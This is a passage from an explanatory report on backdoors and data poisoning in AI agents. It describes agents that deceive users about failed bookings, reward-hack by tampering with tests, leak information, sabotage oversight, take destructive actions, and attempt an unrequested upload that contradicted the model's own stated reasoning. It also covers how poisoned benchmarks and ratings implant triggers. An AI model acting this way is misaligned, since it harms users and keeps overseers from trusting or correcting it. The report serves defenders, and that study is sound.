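| 9 billion parameters | Original model | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion parameters | With backdoor | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
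| 9 billion parameters | After further training | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model was better than the original at terminal tasks and nearly as good at fixing software faults, and its backdoor was as effective as before. A user might well prefer the compromised version, as with Boisvert's agents.

The further training barely changed the larger model's overall scores, although Syros and colleagues write that it recovers "most or all" of the loss. Their claim holds for this model only if runs that hit the time limit are left out. Without those runs, the model scored 57.8% on terminal tasks after the further training, against 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on software faults, against 59.2%. Leaving out the slow runs helps to show whether the model can still solve the problems, but a company using it would still have to deal with them.

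Even so, a lower score would not have warned the company of a backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite a finding that small coding models lose about five points when developers fine-tune them on clean data, and the backdoored models lost about five to seven. Since fine-tuning on clean data can cause a similar drop, and the benchmarks never present the trigger, neither a good score nor a mediocre one is evidence about safety.

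The reinforcement learning left the backdoor intact, probably because the practice tasks, like those in Hu's experiment, did not contain the trigger.

### What a defender could read in the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company that runs a model itself can usually save that reasoning. In Syros's experiment, the compromised agents wrote in their reasoning that they had seen the trigger and were about to act on it. A person or monitoring program reading it would have been clearly warned.

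The backdoor depended heavily on training with such notes. Without them, the smaller model's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0%, and the larger model's fell from 84.1% to zero. On familiar tasks, the larger model still succeeded 60.9% of the time even without the notes.

To benefit, the company has to look at the reasoning itself. In Syros and colleagues' example of the attack, the agent's closing message to the user mentions only the job it was asked to do. They also cite published work that questions how far defenders can rely on visible reasoning.

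### Incidents on public model repositories

Criminals have already used model repositories to spread ordinary malware. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research that found attackers had used such files to take remote control of computers and steal login credentials.

Malware can also come in the code that accompanies a model. Models with an unusual design often need their own program files, which run only with the user's permission. Siddiq and colleagues examined around 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. They describe how an attacker could copy a harmless model, add malicious code and upload it as an improved version, or take over a trusted publisher's account. Users are more likely to grant permission when they recognise the name.

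In this kind of attack, the harmful code runs when the file is loaded, regardless of what the model has learned, and security software can search the code for known patterns. A trained-in backdoor has no separate code to find because it is stored in the same weights the model uses for its normal tasks. It acts through the tools that the company has given the agent. A file format that can hold only numbers protects a company against the malware but not the backdoor. A news report about a "malicious model" could mean either, so it helps to check which.

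The closest thing to a public case of trained-in behaviour came in October 2026 and remains unexplained. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, was testing Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a security benchmark. The task was to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a summary of the company's account, the model first looked at the machine's temporary files, network settings and file-transfer programs. It then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing.

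The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection. The day after Cohere's announcement, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model had been on Hugging Face since 24 August and had more than three million downloads there. Alibaba had not commented by then.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought it was more likely a quirk of training than espionage. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model produced a normal rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Even at one call in 100,000, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would do this about once every 100 days.

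The security company Check Point replayed the incident, as it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It had the model complete the unfinished upload command 64 times. The completions named 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes's analysis on the security blog AlphaHunt, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). This counts against a simple backdoor, since a data thief would presumably have trained the model to send the data to an address they controlled.

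But each replay began after the model had started writing the command, so, as Wes points out, the experiment can't show how often or why the model decides to upload something nobody asked for. Wes concludes that the results are evidence of an unsafe action but don't prove a backdoor, and advises companies not to give the model broad authority until somebody has investigated further.

The incident also shows that an agent's written reasoning may not match what it does next. Just before the upload attempt, the model wrote that it would not use any tools, so a monitor that checked only its reasoning would have missed the attempt. The blocked network connection stopped the upload, and would have done so whatever its cause.

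There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using a trained-in backdoor from a model repository against a real organisation. The Gaperon models contain working backdoors, but their developers announced the backdoors and made them harmless. The lack of known cases may mean that attackers still find malware easier, which would be unsurprising given how much work Syros's team had to do. It may also be because such a backdoor is hard to prove. Cohere had a complete record of what the Qwen model did and still could not establish the cause, and a company whose agent misdirected one payment would probably have less evidence.

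## Agents that are updated from tests and feedback

An agent built on a sound model can still be compromised, because many agents keep changing after launch. Some rewrite their own instructions after tests, and others are trained further on users' ratings. An attacker who can influence those tests or ratings doesn't need access to the model or its original training data.

### Thompson's compiler

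Programmers knew long before language models that a tool could pass a hidden flaw on to its later versions. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run, and programmers use an existing compiler to build the next one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how an attacker could exploit this.

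Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and any compiler built from that clean source with the altered version would still have the same flaw. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

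According to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), the security researchers Karger and Schell described the problem ten years before Thompson. Thompson tried his version on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. The paper's remedy is to rebuild the compiler with an unrelated compiler and compare the results. This works only if a compiler always produces the same program from the same source. An AI agent that improves itself may develop differently on each run, so the check has no direct equivalent for agents.

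### How a coding agent rewrites itself

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker could do something similar to coding agents that produce their own successors. They studied three published research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. As far as they know, nobody uses these systems for production code yet, but they note that Anthropic's Claude Code already writes much of its own next version, with human review.

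The systems all follow a similar loop. The agent attempts a benchmark, here a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The system scores the solutions and records the attempts. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and proposes a change to the agent, which the system then makes. The new version attempts the benchmark, and the system mostly builds on the versions that score best.

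The language model's weights never change in this loop. In these experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly added new tools to itself, while the other two systems rewrote their agents' instructions. The benchmark therefore serves the same purpose as training data. A company can read the altered instructions and tools line by line.

The attacker in this study controls only the benchmark, and might publish a new one or circulate an altered copy of one that developers already use. The main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching data from websites. Code that does this normally verifies the site's identity, because otherwise someone on the network could impersonate the site and read or change the traffic. Only code that skipped this check could pass the poisoned tasks. A clean version of the benchmark had the same tasks, but secure code could pass them.

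### Insecure code on neutral tasks

Once the agents had evolved for 4 to 12 generations, Roesner and Kohno gave them ten new tasks that neither required nor suggested skipping the check. Each agent attempted every task three times, so the numbers in the table are out of 30. Where there are two numbers, they ran the experiment twice.

| System | Model | Insecure solutions after the poisoned benchmark | Insecure solutions after the clean benchmark |
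|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | not tested |

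The researchers used the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents essentially as published, but closed a leak in Hyperagents after Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and model answers in the version history of the task files. In every successful attack, the compromised agent was the one that a user of the system would have run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to compromise. In early trials with its original prompt, it never built a tool that produced insecure code. Roesner and Kohno then rewrote its diagnosis prompt to encourage tools that supply reusable code. An attacker who controls only a benchmark could not make that change, so the result with the new prompt helps explain the system's resistance but isn't a complete attack on it.

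The evolved agents applied what they had learned much too broadly. One instruction was to provide a way to skip the check "when needed", but Sonnet 4.5 skipped it on every neutral task. The behaviour also carried over to larger jobs, such as installing a software package, in which fetching data was a minor step. Across seven compromised agents, 101 of 105 solutions to such jobs were insecure when the task description mentioned a secure connection, and 92 of 105 when only the web address indicated one. The code still worked, so a user who tested only that would not have noticed the security problem.

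The attack works with only some kinds of flaw. The researchers began with five, of which only two passed preliminary trials, and one of those then mostly failed. A later benchmark encouraged agents to accept data without verifying its digital signature. It led to insecure code in 43 of 48 neutral solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Every task in the benchmarks was poisoned, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks hidden in a large, ordinary benchmark would have any effect.

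### What later rounds removed

The researchers then took one compromised agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 neutral solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark used in the later rounds | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
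| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark made to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version made almost no difference, because insecure code works as well as secure code on a non-malicious website. The agent lost no points for writing insecure code, so the scoring did not discourage it.

The failure of the general security benchmark is more worrying. Roesner and Kohno had even added a task about this particular check, but its description didn't mention secure connections, so about half the time the agent passed without using the contaminated tool or instruction. When a task did mention secure connections, the agent still wrote insecure code.

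Only the benchmark made to test for the flaw helped, and a defender could write one only after learning what the flaw was. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent turned it into an exception for special cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. There was only one agent per system, so these results can't show how often each outcome would occur.

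### Why a review committee approved the changes

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, three language models with different instructions review every proposed change before the system makes it. This safeguard did not stop the attack in the runs with Qwen, where all three models endorsed skipping the check everywhere. They treated this as a way to raise the score, and their objections concerned complexity and testing.

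In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the system that proposes changes described the new behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the harmful instruction stayed. They had not been instructed to consider security, and the benchmark score they received improved whenever the agent skipped the check.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto any change that raised a security problem. It approved the first change because, it said, the insecure code was meant only for a test environment and secure code would fail the tests. After that generation, half of the neutral solutions were insecure. The reviewer objected in the next generation, and all the solutions were then secure. This was one short experiment, but it suggests that a reviewer needs the power to block a change regardless of its benchmark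 score. A company would also be wise to withhold the benchmark result from the reviewer.

### What made some systems resistant

In the original prompt, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers ask for improvements to the agent's general coding ability and discourage fixes for particular tasks. They wanted to keep the agent from specialising too narrowly in its benchmark, and the prompt's protection against poisoning seems to have been accidental. Roesner and Kohno caution that they didn't run every system with the same models, so they can't attribute all the differences between systems to the prompts.

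Where a system stored what it had learned also mattered. The Darwin Gödel Machine put the insecure code in a tool that the agent could use or ignore. With gpt-oss-120b, it built one tool that was unsafe by default and then never used it. The other two systems put the lesson in the agent's instructions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, made only tools that were safe by default. It wrote insecure code in both of the other systems, so a company can't rely on a strong model to make up for a weak update process.

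*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar obstacles in SkillOpt, which also does not change the model's weights. SkillOpt maintains a "skill", a document of advice that the model reads before each task, and revises it after comparing the model's answers with reference answers. The attacker contributed some of the tasks, each with a trigger and a false reference answer.

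The attacker poisoned 30% of a question-answering agent's 400 training questions. A backdoor entered the skill in all three runs, and each final agent gave the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions with the trigger and to none of the 200 without it. The attack on a spreadsheet-editing agent failed in all three runs, although 25% of its training tasks were poisoned.

Two ordinary features of SkillOpt blocked the spreadsheet attack. The first is a rule that advice must be general and leave out details of particular tasks, which excluded the specifics the attacker needed. When the researchers relaxed that rule, the full backdoor appeared among the proposed edits in all three runs, but the second feature, a limit on the number of edits per round, kept it out of the skill in two of them. Neither feature is a dependable defence. The question-answering version had nearly the same rule, and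 the backdoor got through anyway. Koh and colleagues think this is partly because a pattern that recurs in 30% of the examples looks like a general one.

The amount of poisoned data did not reliably predict whether the attack worked. In single runs, five false answers among 50 questions planted the backdoor, while 20 among 200 did not. Chance played a large part, because the attack worked only if the system proposed the harmful edit in a round that also raised the overall score.

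SkillOpt accepts or rejects all the edits in a round together, so it can accept a useless or harmful edit along with a useful one. In one test, adding only the backdoor left the score at 0.17. A useful edit alone raised it to 0.37, and the two together raised it to 0.38. Koh and colleagues suggest testing each edit separately, but they haven't yet tried this as a defence.

After the researchers deleted the backdoor from one skill, the agent no longer gave the attacker's answer to any of the 200 triggered questions, and it still answered 174 of 200 ordinary questions correctly. A company would still have to find every copy, and *EVOMAL* (2026) describes coding agents that reproduce a harmful pattern in new skills they write, so the pattern can outlast the skills the attacker planted. Security rules that an agent learns from experience also need checking. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security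 Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), the rules a defence learned from real attacks were so broad that it began to refuse legitimate actions.

### Benchmark data that changes the weights

Developers also train models on data they expect to raise benchmark scores, and if that data is poisoned, the poison does enter the weights. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, at poison rates of 2% to 10%. In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the poisoned data raised the benchmark score and planted a backdoor that worked in 82% to 100% of test cases.

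Some developers have a language model write new training examples based on a benchmark, then discard any that closely resemble the originals. The backdoors also survived this process, with success rates of at least 90%. The study tested only question answering and short-text classification, so it doesn't show that the same method would make an agent take a harmful action. A higher score is even less reassuring if the same people supplied both the dataset and the test.

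### Poisoned preference data

Preference training often relies on a separate reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores as grades.

In an early study of this route, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator who prefers the harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a trigger. They simulated this by altering a public Anthropic preference dataset. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 examples) reduced its accuracy at recognising the safer answer to triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same.

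The chatbot was harder to corrupt than the reward model. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 examples, for the backdoor to carry over to the chatbot. During reinforcement learning, the attacker's prompts are still used, but the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model, not the attacker, scores them. The attacker needed less mislabelled data if training lasted longer or the attack targeted a single harmful topic.

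Some newer training methods don't use preference data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that a dishonest annotator can't poison the feedback when fixed rules check the answers, which is possible for many programming tasks. But it is hard to write a rule that checks whether a purchasing agent's email to a supplier was tactful, so preference data is likely to remain useful for training agents to do much office work.

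### Ratings from ordinary users

Annotators have some relationship with the developer, but many services also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from anyone with an account. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined what one such user could do. Because the user can't write the model's answers, they prompt it in a way that sometimes produces the answer they want, then give that answer a thumbs-up.

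The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which came from the simulated attacker. When asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. General test scores barely changed. For false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, as Souly's team found for poisoned documents.

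The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It usually returned to what it had known before, and even 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks with just the original 200 malicious ratings. The researchers suspect that ratings can more easily shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than teach it a new fact. If so, an agent's habits, such as how it chooses between two familiar ways of handling an order, would be a more likely target than the facts it knows.

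These experiments used assembled sets of ratings and didn't attack a live service, which might filter out suspicious accounts. Another common training method gave much smaller effects, of 11% in the two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers, although the paper describes the two methods' effects as comparable.

Some companies already use data from users' interactions to update deployed agents quickly. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, collects billions of tokens from these interactions in each training cycle and can release a new checkpoint every five hours, which would leave people too little time to test each one at length. Other systems update during a conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that such updates raised models' compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points when a user chose the preceding messages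 for that purpose.

Feedback can also corrupt an agent without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a booking assistant on ratings from simulated customers. The booking tool always failed, and customers tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it. They couldn't see the tool's error messages, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. If our pump maker retrained its purchasing agent on buyers' ratings alone, the agent might learn to report orders it never placed. Comparing its reports with the procurement system's records would prevent false reports from getting good ratings.

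In a related experiment with a chatbot that gave personal advice, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest, much as a backdoored model does when its trigger is absent. Mixing safety examples into training reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

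The best-documented real case also had no attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automatic tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

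OpenAI noticed the problem within days and took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. A change that appeared only in one company's purchasing work would probably have taken much longer to notice.

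## Training data that changes an agent's conduct in general

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users affected everyone who talked to it, whatever they asked about. Training data can also cause more serious general changes, making an agent more likely to deceive people or break rules in situations the data never covered. A company that suspects a backdoor with a fixed payload can at least look for one particular action, but after a general change, the harmful action could be anything the agent's permissions allow.

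Most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained models on bad data to see what would happen. Only a few studies simulated an attacker.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that a narrow set of bad examples could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests adapted from the data behind *Sleeper Agents*. Every answer in the training data contained insecure code that the user had not asked for, and none gave a warning. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly.

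*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive in ways no developer would want. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 65% when the prompts resembled the programming tasks.

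Betley's team also trained one control model on secure answers to the same requests, and another on the same insecure code but with user requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the user's request made the difference, because it explains the insecure code without any bad intentions on the assistant's part.

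That explanation now looks incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained on the "teaching" data the same questions, but presented the questions as material for a class. These models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

In another version of the original experiment, the model learned to write insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code otherwise, and it became misaligned only when the trigger was present. Some of the same researchers later built a similar case from harmless-looking data. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal facts that match Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. In Dubiński's tests, models trained this way gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers when the question used that format,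 and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. A reviewer reading the 90 facts one at a time would have had little reason to remove any of them.

OpenAI researchers repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when reading through training data, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

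The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when the team rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. An organisation that buys practice tasks therefore has to worry about the graders as well as the example answers. Wang and colleagues mention that an attacker could use a developer's fine-tuning service in this way, with data that is wrong but looks innocuous, though they were not simulating an attack.

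Misalignment rates vary a great deal with the training data. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London had found higher rates in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports than in models trained on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. In Wang's experiments, for example, models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

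### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Making 25% of the answers wrong was enough to misalign the model on unrelated questions when the data was health advice, but code took 75% and the effect was mild. Because every set was the same size, the results can't show whether the number of bad examples matters more than their share.

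These thresholds may also be too high, because they come from ordinary test questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with clean chat data and found almost no misalignment in GPT-4o on the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then told models trained on data with 20% insecure code to answer in a format borrowed from programming, and 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Some misalignment still appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

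The same team also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. If traces in the pump maker's training set showed dishonest handling of one kind of order, the purchasing agent might similarly pass a general test but misbehave in work that resembles those orders.

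Mixing in clean data doesn't always hide this kind of change well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice mixed with unrelated chat. The mixing sometimes made them slightly less misaligned, but the subject of the bad advice affected misalignment far more.

A very small share of the training data can be enough to change an agent's conduct if later training rewards the behaviour. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking, the model learned to do it, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. Khalifa and colleagues say this could happen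 by accident, with no attacker involved, when developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs.

The share of bad data is a rough measure because some bad examples do much more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misaligned behaviour to individual training examples and concluded that sorting data into good and bad misses important parts of the effect.

### From answers to actions

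Most of these experiments used questions and answers, but a model that gives malicious answers may still do its job properly. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested whether training on bad traces of tool use changes what an agent does. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 1,000 traces at a time. In some, the agent shut down another agent's process or used resources without permission.

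Dixit then placed the trained agent in a simulated scenario from Anthropic, where it could leak confidential information. Nothing in the training traces had taught it to leak. The table shows how often it leaked the information in 1,000 runs.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Traces with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same traces with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
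| Traces written as harmless from the start, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Traces written as harmless from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| A public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

A large part of the increase came from training on harmless traces, so a comparison with the original model alone would overstate the effect of the harmful ones. The shift was also narrow. Blackmail stayed below 3% in all the models, and none of them schemed in separate tests. All the leaking results come from one scenario with one wording, and Dixit acknowledges that a different prompt might change them. Scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts for all the trained models, so a buyer could not have used them to identify which one leaked most.

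Studies of ordinary training also found changes in conduct. Wang's team trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers in their main test, but it deceived users more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) examined agents trained for web browsing and programming. They added automatically chosen prefixes that encouraged the agents to refuse harmful tasks, which made the agents safer without making them less effective.

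### How far clean training reverses it

Wang and colleagues found the change easy to undo. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

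Dubiński's team tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate was about ten times as high with the programming format, but still only 0.41%. For this model and this kind of data, the result is less worrying than the paper's general warning about hidden misalignment suggests.

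Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models learned to cheat during realistic reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chats then reduced misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who repairs an agent with clean conversations and then tests it only in conversation could easily miss the remaining misalignment.

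Developers can also try to prevent the change through "inoculation prompting". They add an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as permitted or expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. MacDiarmid's team reported that this reduced misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it in training its Claude models.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the added instruction could itself become a trigger. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the researchers repeated the instruction. The rate was 11.6% if the model had trained on its own answers instead of another model's. Harmless instructions with similar wording sometimes had the same effect, and so did some with the opposite meaning. In another model, training on written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

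### Why narrow training has broad effects

In Wang's controls, further training on correct answers did no such damage, which counts against the explanation that any further training weakens a model's safety training. Wang's team also saw strong effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and so had little safety training to weaken. Dixit's results with harmless traces, however, suggest that this general weakening does play some part in agents.

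Wang and colleagues think the model adopts a character it already knows. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad data. The most influential one normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. To test whether it caused the behaviour, they added a multiple of the feature's direction, *d*, to the model's internal activity, *h*:

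h′ = h + αd

A positive α made the original GPT-4o start giving misaligned answers, and a negative α reduced them in the misaligned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns many such characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the bad characters because they make those answers more likely, which also brings out the characters' other habits. Some reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona".

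*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results are good evidence that such features can control the behaviour, but they don't explain why training on insecure code strengthens the features instead of just teaching the model to write insecure code.

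Soligo et al. (2026) address this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field only, but that training doesn't normally lead there. To get the narrow result, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour:

total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's predictions differ from the old model's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The general solution fitted the bad advice better and was less sensitive to small disturbances. According to the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a narrowly misaligned model drifted back to the general solution when training continued without the penalty.

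In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to get a better-behaved model by changing the learning schedule, but did not succeed. They also found that a model's internal activity before the bad training could be used to predict which questions it would later answer badly, so part of that pattern must come from tendencies the model already had.

The two accounts complement each other fairly well. Soligo's team explain why training favours a general change, and Wang's team describe what the model becomes. Neither team explains how a general idea of badness forms during pretraining, which Soligo's team list as an open problem.

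### Subliminal learning

The training data behind emergent misalignment is bad in some way that a careful reader could find. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), however, described a model that picked up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits. In a typical experiment, the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a student model on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, the answer was sometimes the cat. Many of the traits were harmless, but the researchers found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way.

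Cloud's team found the effect reliably only when teacher and student shared the same base model. They reported it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. One explanation is that imitation pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, so a student that started from the same weights may end up close enough to the teacher to share habits that never appeared in the training text.

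*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common way of training an adapter instead of the whole model. If that is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights may be at less risk. The main experiments with agents all used adapters, so they can't show whether retraining the whole model is safer.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher then produced 400 traces of safe tasks, such as writing reports. The team removed every trace that contained a word or tool connected with deletion and trained a student agent only on the rest.

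The team then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in a simulated system where its actions took effect. They compared it with the original model and with students of two harmless teachers. One of these teachers was trained on the same tasks as the destructive teacher but with reversible actions. All the models had 8 billion parameters.

| Agent | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something by the end |
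|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The fairest comparison is with the reversible teacher, and the gap there is still about 20 percentage points on both measures. But results varied widely between training runs. In a simpler test where the agent only stated its plan, three students of the same kind of teacher chose a destructive action in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. Dang and colleagues also tested a different bad habit on a more realistic benchmark of terminal tasks, but the effect was so small that they do not rely on it.

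The agents still mostly obeyed explicit rules. When the instructions forbade destruction, students took a destructive action in 0–3% of trials in all but one case, where the rate was 14.1%. Writing a clear prohibition into the agent's instructions might therefore protect the pump maker from much of the harm. The team also tried to pass on a destructive habit that depended on a trigger, but the students did not learn it, perhaps because the teacher had learned it too weakly.

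### What this means for filtering by content

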